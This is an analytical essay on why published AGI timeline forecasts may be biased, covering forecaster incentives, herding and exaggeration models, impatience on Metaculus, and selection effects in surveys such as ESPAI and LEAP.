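Campaigners disagree about whether dates help. In a discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that timelines are a poor way to persuade the public or elites because they cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. If more campaigners adopt this view, people who think AGI is near will talk about the danger without giving a date, and the average of public forecasts will lose some of its earliest dates.

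### Fear of looking foolish

AI researchers have embarrassed themselves before by predicting faster progress than the field delivered. Several times, funding collapsed after bold promises failed, in periods known as "AI winters". Researchers who remember this have reason to sound cautious, and in the late 2010s some of the most famous, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, said publicly that human-level AI was a long way off. They may well have believed it, but a colleague who privately expected AGI by 2030 would have known that saying so might make them look like a crank.

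Predicting a late date is also safer for a forecaster's career. A prediction of AGI by 2028 could be proven wrong within about two years. Someone who predicts 2060 will look wrong before then only if AGI comes early, in which case many other forecasters will have been wrong too.

Which forecasts are embarrassing depends on the audience. An academic economist may feel foolish predicting AGI by 2029, while someone whose friends all work on AI safety may feel just as foolish predicting 2060. Fear of ridicule can therefore push the economist's published date later and the other person's earlier, and an average across the two groups will depend heavily on how many people from each publish. The fear of sounding like a crank has probably weakened since the heads of large companies began predicting powerful AI within years, so it may have had a larger effect on published forecasts in 2016 than it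 does now.

### The argument that short timelines are a scam

In 2019, a critic of AI forecasting argued online that talk of AGI within 20 years had become something like a scam. The critic had in mind an AI organisation that said AGI was probably coming soon. Outsiders couldn't disprove this claim because the organisation kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would bring AGI even sooner.

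The critic argued that forecasting early dates attracts money. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. He later won one of the European Union's largest research grants, but the project did not produce the simulation. Fear of a rival can also attract money. Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers in 1982, and American researchers used it to argue for more funding at home. When the project ended disappointingly ten years later, some computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat.

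The critic also thought that AI researchers punished sceptics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in 1965, his colleagues in AI avoided being seen at lunch with him. In 2018, some researchers who agreed with the psychologist Gary Marcus about the limits of deep learning still faulted him for not offering a better method. If people only listen to critics who have a plan for building AGI, every criticism they hear will come with a new reason to expect AGI.

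One critic objected to the word "scam" because they did not think most people were consciously lying, and said motivated reasoning was much more common. If so, the forecasts are honest but may be mistaken, which is error rather than shading. Selection may also occur if funders support people who expect AGI soon and sceptics can't afford to spend their time on forecasting.

Others replied that many people with short timelines worked for nonprofits or universities and had no product to sell. But these organisations can also benefit from short timelines, since a think tank that advises on a dangerous technology gets more work if people think the danger is close. Short timelines don't always help with funding, though. A laboratory that wants money for a ten-year research programme would weaken its case by telling funders that AGI will arrive in two years.

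A better reply was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, so listing the motives on one side can't show which side's are stronger. Several participants said that most AI researchers at the time thought AGI was distant, partly because they feared another collapse in funding.

Even a proven motive to exaggerate wouldn't show that AGI is far away. If a fundraiser would announce an early date whatever the evidence, listeners learn nothing about timing from the announcement. They should return to the estimate they held before hearing it, not a later one.

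The debate also had its own selection effect. The critic admitted that they would have written a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for early AGI had seemed convincing. Some believers in early AGI don't reply in full because they fear speeding up a race, so the sceptical case can look stronger than it is.

Events since 2019 have supported the people the essay criticised more than the essay itself. Todd's review found that nearly everyone underestimated recent AI progress, and one participant in the debate admitted six years later that they had badly underestimated AI's practical impact. The critic was right that money and status distort forecasts, but was probably wrong about which way the public should have adjusted for this.

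### Blending in and standing out

Forecasters who care only about being thought accurate may still have reason to publish something other than their best estimate. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that forecasters who want a good reputation can shift their forecasts towards the consensus, while those who want to win a contest shift theirs away from it.

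Suppose everyone knows the consensus date for a milestone is 2040. A forecaster has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 2030 and is as reliable as the consensus. The honest forecast is 2035, halfway between the two.

Readers who assume the forecaster is honest can infer from a published forecast of 2035 that the private evidence pointed to 2030. When the milestone arrives, they will judge the forecaster by how close that evidence was to the actual date. The forecaster's best guess of the actual date is 2035, so the forecaster wants readers to think the evidence pointed to 2035. To do that, the forecaster has to publish 2037.5, halfway between 2035 and 2040.

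In a contest that only the closest forecast wins, a forecaster who is right about a date far from 2040 shares the prize with fewer people, because most rivals stay fairly near 2040. Forecasters can therefore face less competition by moving slightly away from the date they actually believe is most likely, which hardly reduces their chance of being right.

Let τ be the precision of the private evidence and ν the precision of the consensus, where higher precision means less uncertainty. An honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of τ/(τ + ν). A forecaster who is protecting a reputation, and whom readers take at face value, gives it the square of that weight. In a contest with very many entrants, the weight is (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν. With equal precisions, the results are:

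| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private evidence | Forecast if evidence points to 2030 | Forecast if evidence points to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 2035 | 2045 |
| Reputation | 25% | 2037.5 | 2042.5 |
| Winning a contest | 62% | 2033.8 | 2046.2 |

If equal numbers of forecasters have early and late evidence, the mean is 2040 in every row and only the spread changes. But if new research gives everyone evidence that points to 2030, the mean of the honest forecasts falls to 2035, while the mean of the reputation-minded ones falls only to 2037.5. When AI progress repeatedly surprises people, this herding makes the public average change too slowly.

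Readers may eventually realise that forecasters are shading their forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then can't convey their exact evidence, because readers would allow for the shading and forecasters would want to shade further. In the simplest outcome, a forecaster can credibly say only "earlier than the consensus" or "later". If the consensus is 2040, with a standard deviation of ten years, those two messages amount to roughly 2034 and 2046. This may be one reason why experts so often say that AGI will come "sooner than people think" without saying how much sooner.

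Evidence from economics suggests that many forecasters prefer to stand out. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, analysed 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimate that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 27%, about twice the 13% that an honest forecaster would have given it. They acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so some of these forecasters may have been sincere.

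Other evidence suggests that forecasters herd. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) cites an estimate that about 75% of the financial analysts in one data set tended to herd and about 10% did the opposite. However, Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasters with poor information will also stay close together, so a narrow range of forecasts doesn't prove that anyone is copying.

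Unlike growth forecasts, AGI forecasts may take decades to check. Marinovic and colleagues argue that if readers could never check forecasts, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the consensus. But this assumes that forecasters don't know how good their own information is. Those who do know can show their ability by taking an extreme position, since people with good information have more reason to depart from the consensus. Confident forecasters may therefore exaggerate, while unsure ones stay close to the consensus.

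Public forecasts of AGI are also spread over decades, and this weak consensus should reduce herding because there is no single safe date to give. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, participants who wanted to seem well informed were more likely to report truthfully when the right answer was more uncertain.

An audience that prefers extreme forecasts need not make experts exaggerate. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge who must choose between an expert and an impostor. The judge's own information rules out some claims. When both speakers remain plausible, she favours the one with the more extreme message. This removes the advantage of making cautious claims, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

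A journalist choosing which AI forecaster to interview is in a similar position, but usually can't rule out either speaker. Someone who knows Roman history can catch a fake historian in an obvious mistake, but hardly anyone can say today whether a forecast of 2029 or 2045 is clearly wrong. A preference for extreme AI forecasts therefore probably attracts impostors without doing much to expose them.

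Concern for reputation can also lead forecasters to keep repeating a forecast they no longer believe. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models experts who make a forecast, see new evidence and then forecast again. In the model, they may report their first view honestly and then repeat it whatever they learn, because changing it would hurt their reputation more than being accurate would benefit them. Groups that revise on a regular schedule, as the AI Futures Project does, probably have less of this problem because their readers expect the date to change.

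Forecasting contests add a reason to exaggerate probabilities as well as dates. On a single yes-or-no question, a forecaster who answers 99% beats everyone who answers 70% if the event happens. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that dishonest reporting can persist in contests with many questions, though under some conditions entrants stay close to the truth. Exaggeration does less harm than herding because a reader who understands the contest can infer the forecaster's evidence. It may even make the average forecast more accurate. If ten forecasters have independent evidence pointing to 2030, they should together conclude that the date is about 2031. But each would honestly forecast 2035, and averaging those forecasts counts the same consensus ten times. Their exaggerated forecasts of 2033.8 would bring the average closer to 2031.

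### Why early arrival pays sooner

Hoga and Lehmann identify a motive that pushes forecasts only upward on questions like those about AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a high probability that AI will reach a milestone by 2030. The forecast can be proved right as soon as the milestone arrives, perhaps in 2027, but can't be proved wrong until the end of 2030. A forecaster who would rather have praise now than later therefore gains by overstating the probability.

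This happens even under a proper scoring rule, which normally makes honest reporting of probabilities the best strategy. Hoga and Lehmann explain it with a best-of-three match in which Alice leads Bob 1–0 and a forecaster must state the probability that Alice wins the match. Alice could win it in the second game or the third, but Bob could win it only in the third. The forecaster is scored as soon as the match ends and values earlier scores more.

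Let E be the forecaster's real belief that Alice will win, P the chance that she wins in the second game, and G the probability the forecaster reports. The discount rate r means that a score after the second game matters 1 + r times as much as the same score after the third. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is (1 − G)² if Alice wins and G² if she loses. The expected penalty, as the forecaster values it, is:

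(E + Pr)(1 − G)² + (1 − E)G²

The extra Pr is there because mistakes about an early win hurt more. The report that makes this penalty smallest is:

G = (E + Pr) / (1 + Pr)

If r is zero, or Alice can't win early, G equals E and the forecaster reports honestly. Otherwise G is higher than E. If the question were whether Bob will win, the same forecaster would report too low a probability, because Bob can't win early.

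An analyst who knew P and r could recover the real belief by turning the formula round:

E = G − Pr(1 − G)

For example, suppose a forecaster reports a 40% chance that AI will reach a milestone by 2030. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of it happening in the first half of the time until then, and values early praise 50% more than late praise. Then Pr is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the forecaster's real belief is 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.34, so discounting has raised the reported forecast by six percentage points.

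The answer is sensitive to r, which nobody can observe. The forecaster's real belief would be about 39% if they valued early praise only 10% more, and 28% if they valued it twice as much.

Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for people who forecast a whole range of dates. If the forecaster receives a score when the event happens and discounts later scores, the best report gives a probability of arrival by each date that is at least as high as the forecaster's true belief. The size of the shift depends on the wait. For example, a forecaster who is certain that a milestone will arrive within 20 years, and thinks it equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, has an honest median of ten years. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the best median to report is about 7.6 years, and at 10% it is about 5.7.

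### The test on Metaculus

To see whether real forecasters do this, Hoga and Lehmann examined 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which awards points soon after each question is settled. They classified 775 as having a fixed date, such as whether the winner of the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics would break the Olympic record. Another 798 had an open date and could be settled early as a yes but not as a no, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. They set most of the others aside, either for a separate check or because the incentive was unclear.

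If forecasters overstate the chance that events will happen early, open-date events should happen less often than predicted, but fixed-date events should not. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and open-date events 17.1% of the time.

The two sets of questions covered different subjects, with far more elections among the fixed-date ones, and may have attracted different people. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted the questions to balance their topics and compared each forecaster's answers on the two types, using the 202 forecasters who had made enough predictions of both. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average prediction was about 79% on open-date questions and about 70% on fixed-date ones. For events that happened 30% of the time, the averages were 36.4% and 32.9%.

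This is good evidence that people overestimate open-date events on Metaculus, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. Under the two-period formula, impatience alone would turn a belief of 70% into a report of 79% only if early points were worth at least 61% more to the forecaster than late ones. Half of the forecasts covered less than 118 days, and few people are that impatient about money over so short a time, though some may be about points on a website.

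The error is also largest where the theory predicts almost none. Someone who is nearly sure that an event will happen has little room to exaggerate. But when Metaculus forecasters were almost certain that open-date events would happen, fewer than 90% of those events did. People may simply underestimate delays, or forget how many things have to go right before a deadline.

Hoga and Lehmann agree that their data can't completely separate impatience from a mistaken belief tied to open-date questions. They favour impatience because predictions were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, which a simple habit of answering yes can't explain. But people who really believed that things would change sooner than they do would also underestimate the chance of no change. If forecasters believe what they report, removing the incentive to exaggerate would not fix the error.

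The results may also not apply to AGI forecasts. Only 2% of the fixed-date predictions and 3% of the open-date ones concerned AI, and most forecasts were for less than a year ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger distortion over longer periods because there is more time to discount. That seems right for a forecaster who wants points, but someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2045 may hardly think about points.

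Hoga and Lehmann note that impatience can improve accuracy when it offsets another bias. This may have happened with AI. If forecasters' honest beliefs were too cautious, as Todd's findings suggest, overstating the chance of early arrival would have moved their published forecasts closer to what happened.

### Four ways to reduce the distortion

As a first remedy, Hoga and Lehmann consider awarding more points for later success. If a forecaster values early points 50% more than late ones, the platform could award 50% more points for late results. This would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the platform would need to know each forecaster's discount rate, and its scores would become hard to understand.

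They prefer to replace open-date questions with fixed-date ones. A platform could ask whether AI will have reached a milestone by 1 January 2030, rather than when it will reach it, and award no points before that day even if the answer is obvious in 2027. Asking the same question about several dates would give a rough timeline. But a forecaster may not care about points awarded in 2045, and no platform can stop the public from praising someone whose prediction comes true early.

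A third option is to stop rewarding forecasts. This would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but also much of the incentive to think carefully. It might not work, because the rewards on Metaculus were mostly reputational, and people who publish under their own names will gain or lose reputation whether or not anyone scores their forecasts.

The last option is to correct existing forecasts with a formula like the one above. An analyst would have to know how much each forecaster exaggerates, but Hoga and Lehmann's study doesn't provide a figure for AGI. Applying the example's six-point correction to every AI forecast would introduce an arbitrary bias. An analyst could instead try several discount rates and report the range. For the forecast of 40%, rates from 10% to 100% put the forecaster's real belief between 28% and 39%.

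## How surveys, forecasting platforms and databases select opinions

Most people come across AI forecasts in collections, such as surveys, forecasting websites and databases of quotations. Whoever builds the collection decides whom to ask and what counts as a forecast. These choices can shift the average forecast even if every forecaster is honest and willing to share their views.

### Who becomes an AI researcher

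A survey of experts can only include people who chose to become experts. In the mid-2010s, AI Impacts argued that optimists are more likely to go into AI, and that the most optimistic researchers are more likely to specialise in AGI.

AI Impacts looked for this pattern in a database of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other specialties. Researchers in those other specialties expected it earlier than people outside the field, though that comparison relied on small and ambiguous samples.

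Expertise could produce the same gap. Someone who works on AGI may know about promising methods that a specialist in speech recognition has never studied. If AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they were better informed, an analyst who moved their forecasts later would be discarding information. AI Impacts acknowledged that it could not rule this out. It also mentioned wishful thinking and people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take.

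Newer surveys offer two weak tests. If learning about AI made people expect earlier dates, experienced researchers' forecasts should differ from newcomers'. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues found no significant link between the date people expected and their years in the field or citations. This is slight evidence against expertise as the reason for earlier forecasts, but each group compared had only 36 to 65 people, and those who joined the field in 1995 may have had different reasons for joining than those who joined in 2020.

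The other test is evidence against selection. Few people become economists because they are optimistic about AI, so if career choice shifted forecasts by decades, computer scientists should expect much faster progress than economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between the two groups, few of them statistically significant. However, the panel's organisers chose many of the economists because they study AI.

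Career choice distorts a public average only if some groups publish more than their share of forecasts. In MIRI's database, AGI researchers made 13 of the 29 statements by AI researchers since 2000. If they were 5% of all AI researchers and gave dates 20 years earlier than the rest, the mean of the published statements would be about eight years earlier than the mean for all AI researchers. This would be a selection effect even if the AGI researchers were right and their overrepresentation made the published mean more accurate.

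### Which predictions a database records

A companion analysis by AI Impacts describes how people tend to state unusual beliefs and to talk more about dangers that seem close. Its example of the first is that "homeopathy works" got more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably didn't reflect what most people believed. Publishers probably strengthen the second tendency because they prefer alarming books.

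Databases leave out some predictions. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The test requires a machine to convince people in conversation that it is human. Both men had taken a position on the same year, but MIRI's database recorded a prediction by Kurzweil and none by Kapor, so an average of the entries would have included the optimist but not the sceptic.

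Kapor's view is harder to use, because "not by 2029" could mean 2035 or never. Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a study, but they keep the patient in the data and record that the patient survived at least that long.

The database also included several forecasts of 70 years from a single group. Someone had apparently asked its members whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The database recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and omitted the other answers. If the question had been about 30 years, the database would have contained forecasts of 30 years from people with the same beliefs.

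AI Impacts later corrected at least some of these errors. To estimate the combined effect of all the publication biases, it compared public statements with surveys, where it expected the biases to be much weaker. People usually agree to take a survey before they see the questions, and answering one takes far less effort than writing a book. The median date in surveys was less than a decade later than in public statements, which AI Impacts called a very rough estimate.

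This figure measures something different from its claim that optimistic experts bias predictions by decades, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Most of the surveys also went to AI researchers, so career choice affected both the surveys and the statements, and comparing the two couldn't reveal its effect.

Both estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they describe predictions from a time when few people expected human-level AI within ten years and the heads of large companies weren't giving dates. An analyst in 2026 who moved a forecast from 2031 to 2051 to correct for optimism would be relying on a gap between other forecasters in an earlier period. Experts have also recently expected too little progress rather than too much.

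### Who answers ESPAI

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

Inviting every author prevents the organisers from favouring people whose views they like, but it misses researchers who don't publish. An engineer who spends the year on a company's secret model may have no paper at any of the conferences. Industry researchers who were invited were also less likely to respond, and their share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents. ESPAI therefore probably includes few of the insiders whose forecasts would be most informative.

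The organisers tried to attract people who had no special interest in the subject. They offered $50 to one test group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 to complete the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the invitation included the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could find out more.

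They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. Most such traits had no significant link with when respondents expected human-level AI.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says researchers with such degrees were only 84% as likely as average to respond. They made up about 39% of those who answered the question, so their true share of researchers would be about 46%. Weighting their answers to match that share would move the average forecast earlier by a little under a year.

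The wording of the questions mattered far more. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers reached a 50% chance of human-level AI after 34 years. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their answers reached 50% after 17 years. Respondents got one version or the other at random, so selection can't explain that gap.

Comparing traits can't show whether people's opinions affected their decision to respond. Suppose 18% of researchers who expect human-level AI before the median date among all researchers respond, and 12% of the rest do. The overall response rate would still be 15%, but 60% of respondents would come from the early half. The survey's median would then be a date by which only about 42% of all researchers expect human-level AI. Such a large difference in response rates would be surprising, given how vague the invitation was.

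Grace and colleagues argue that enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample, because only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about its social impacts. But 1,113 people, about two in five, said they had thought about those impacts at least "a lot", described in the survey as enough to have their own views. No matching figure exists for the people who didn't respond, so this share could be normal for the field or a sign that interested people were more likely to respond.

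AI Impacts says that people concerned about AI safety probably take part more often, and a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. To test whether this had inflated the survey's estimate of extinction risk, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought little about the subject. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is reassuring about the risk estimate but not necessarily about the timeline forecasts, because people who worry equally about AI could still expect it at very different times.

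In 2023, 492 people opened the survey, saw the questions and left without answering any. They were about 15% of all who opened it. Of the respondents, 95% finished.

In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they were declining. Tens of thousands received the invitation and only 12 used the link. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. These answers show that some people refuse because of their opinions. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this is, especially since people who explain a refusal probably feel strongly.

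The 2024 forecasts took much longer to appear. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" after the journal article on the 2023 survey appeared that October. Delays like this also affect which forecasts reach the public. In spring 2026, reviewers were still citing answers that researchers had given in October 2023, before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1.

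### Who sits on the LEAP panel

ESPAI's organisers invited every author they could find, while LEAP's organisers looked for experts policymakers were most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues invited highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, people who had worked on leading AI models, and research staff at policy institutes. They also let invitees recommend others, which added 172 people to the list.

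A total of 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked on policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also included 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

Murphy and colleagues give the size of their lists and the number of participants from each. Dividing participants by list size gives a rough response rate, assuming everyone on the list received an invitation.

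| Invited as | People listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy experts | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| All four groups | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |

The other 59 experts presumably joined after someone recommended them. By contrast, 60 of the 67 superforecasters the organisers invited took part. Taking part in LEAP is a much bigger commitment than answering ESPAI. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey and earn $2,000 for a full year, plus possible prizes for accuracy. Superforecasters already forecast for pleasure or money, while a busy laboratory researcher may see little reason to start.

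About 28% of the panel's respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the experts invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about advanced AI. Ties were defined broadly, to include anyone who worked on AI safety. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. If both groups expect fast progress, having too many people with ties to the movement would make the panel's forecasts too early, while having too few laboratory staff would make them too late.

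Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both differences by weighting people's answers so that the panel roughly matched the invitation list on these traits and several others, such as age, education and continent. After weighting, laboratory staff accounted for 16% of the panel and people with ties to effective altruism for 12%. The weighting hardly changed the main results.

That is good evidence that neither difference had much effect on the published medians. But the weighting only gives about twice as much influence to the laboratory staff who responded. It can't add the views of those who declined. An employee who has just seen alarming results from a secret model has a reason to avoid a monthly survey about AI progress. If many such employees declined, the staff who responded would represent them poorly, however much weight they received.

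Panels also lose members. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by another 4% before the third. By June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had reached its eighth wave and begun to repeat questions from the first. If the people who stayed are those most impressed by AI, the panel's median could move earlier without anyone changing their mind. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the same people's earlier and later answers.

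The make-up of the panel can also affect which forecasts are judged right. LEAP asked members which of three descriptions of AI progress, from slow to rapid, the panel would choose in 2030, so the panel both makes the forecast and later decides the outcome. If sceptics leave before then, the remaining members may choose "rapid" for events the original panel would have called "moderate". The institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism, it changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

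### Who forecasts on Metaculus

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast on whatever interests them, so there is no response rate to calculate and no group of non-respondents to compare with. People who think AGI is a silly idea probably forecast on other topics, such as elections. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so forecasters who update their answers count for more than those who lose interest.

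The median can therefore move when the crowd changes. Suppose 60 people forecast 2040 for some milestone and 40 forecast 2030, so the median is 2040. A company then releases an impressive model, and 30 excited newcomers join and forecast 2030. The median falls to 2030, although none of the first 100 people changed their forecast.

According to Grace and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Many forecasters surely changed their minds, given how much news there was, but nobody can tell from the public median how much of the fall came from newcomers. To find out, someone would have to follow the same accounts over the whole period. The same problem affects research that treats a fall in the median after a model's release as a sign that informed people were impressed.

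Metaculus users can propose questions as well as answer them, and they tend to propose questions about events they consider possible and interesting. A question on whether AI will design a new drug by 2030 is much more likely to appear than one on whether AI will make no difference to plumbing. Someone who read the questions without the probabilities would probably expect a great deal of change. The platform also needs questions it can settle clearly, which favours test scores over vaguer outcomes such as whether AI makes most office workers more productive.

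Metaculus's best-known AGI question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". If a company built such a system and kept it secret for a year, the answer would be a year after the system first existed. A well-informed forecaster should allow for that delay, so some of the gap between the Metaculus date and an insider's date may come from the question's wording. The site's scoring can also push forecasts earlier.

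### Guessing what colleagues think

If people publish an unrepresentative sample of their opinions, their colleagues may misjudge what the profession believes. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in early 2025 how likely it was that someone would create a "digital mind", a computer system capable of subjective experience, by 2040. They also asked each person to guess the median answer of other experts in their own group, and accurate guesses could earn extra pay.

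| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI research and policy experts guessed 18 percentage points too low, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Caviola and Saad suggest that people who expect digital minds soon may feel social or professional pressure not to say so, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. If the same happened with AGI, experts would publish later dates than they privately believed, and each would think their private view was unusual.

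But the experts may have guessed their profession's views correctly, because the people who took the survey may not have been typical of it. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups and personal contacts, and they say their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. If the median for all AI research and policy experts was about 32%, a sample with too many such people could still have produced 50%. One participant expected digital-minds experts to give high estimates because of who would choose to take part.

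Participants may also have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that their colleagues were too cautious. Any of these explanations could fit the AI experts. Pressure to stay quiet is a weaker explanation for the philosophers and other academics, who guessed almost exactly right, although they may feel freer to speculate about machine consciousness. The professional forecasters guessed much too high, but there were only seven of them.

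Caviola and Saad don't claim to know which explanation is right. The most likely one seems to be that their sample was enthusiastic, since they had already identified that problem for other reasons. A better test would ask people to guess the median for both the survey's participants and everyone in their profession. ESPAI more simply asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", but the survey didn't ask whether they expected it earlier or later.

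### When reviews count one opinion several times

Looking for agreement among several collections can help offset the filters in each, but only if the collections are independent. In a review that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "independent" approaches, and argue that the signal is stronger because all of them have moved towards earlier dates.

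These sources are less independent than they seem. The review takes its headline survey dates from ESPAI and also uses Metaculus forecasts. The ESPAI paper compares its results with Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours also uses Metaculus in its review. Someone who read all three would see the Metaculus forecast three times and might think three groups had reached similar conclusions.

The same person can also appear under different headings. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2052 for transformative AI from "biological anchors", a model Ajeya Cotra built by comparing the computing power of AI systems with that of brains. Among forecasts based on judgement, they list a median of 2040, which was Cotra's personal estimate two years later. They also list 2060 from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra and drew on the model, so the three forecasts are hardly independent.

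Forecasters also read published forecasts before they make their own. One participant in Caviola and Saad's digital-minds survey cited an earlier ESPAI survey as a reason for their answer. Another started from a published figure of 0.1% for the chance of digital minds by 2030. The philosophers who published that figure had chosen it as a deliberately low minimum and said the real chance was much higher. The survey then recorded an answer based on that minimum as an expert's forecast.

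A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n forecasts have errors of similar size, which average out to zero, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasts is 0.5, five forecasts are worth about 1.7 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.8, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two. Nobody knows the true correlation between AI forecasts, but people who read the same reports and react to the same model releases probably make many of the same mistakes.

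Among the older forecasts that Grace and colleagues list, those based on judgement agreed more closely than those based on models. The judgement-based forecasts, including the group's own surveys of when machines would outperform people at every task, gave medians between 2039 and 2060 at the time. The models gave dates from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Forecasters who relied on judgement may have agreed because they influenced each other, or because they all sensibly ignored the strangest models.

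Agreement about the direction of change has a similar weakness. ESPAI's dates and the Metaculus median both moved earlier after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Both groups of forecasters were right to react if those models were good evidence of fast progress, but they were reacting to the same evidence. An analyst who moved a forecast once for ESPAI and again for Metaculus would count that evidence twice.

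AI may make the repetition worse. Language models drafted most of the RAND review, while its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. Such models learn about AGI timelines from published writing, which often repeats the best-known forecasts. Researchers who rely on these models to find sources may therefore keep returning to the same few surveys and websites.

An analyst can avoid the simplest kind of double counting by tracing each number to the people who supplied it and counting each group once. It is harder to correct for the influence of shared reading, because forecasters seldom list what influenced them. Survey designers could ask respondents which published forecasts they had seen, then compare the answers of those who had and hadn't seen the best-known ones.

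## Which way public forecasts have erred

Most AI forecasts that could be checked by late 2026 had underestimated the pace of progress. Todd's scorecard of October 2026 covers 18 months of progress and several kinds of forecaster. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that anything a company leader expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

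### Forecasts that events overtook

Much of the evidence comes from two measures of AI ability. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
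|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | General public, 2025 | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes, published in May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
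| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | ESPAI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

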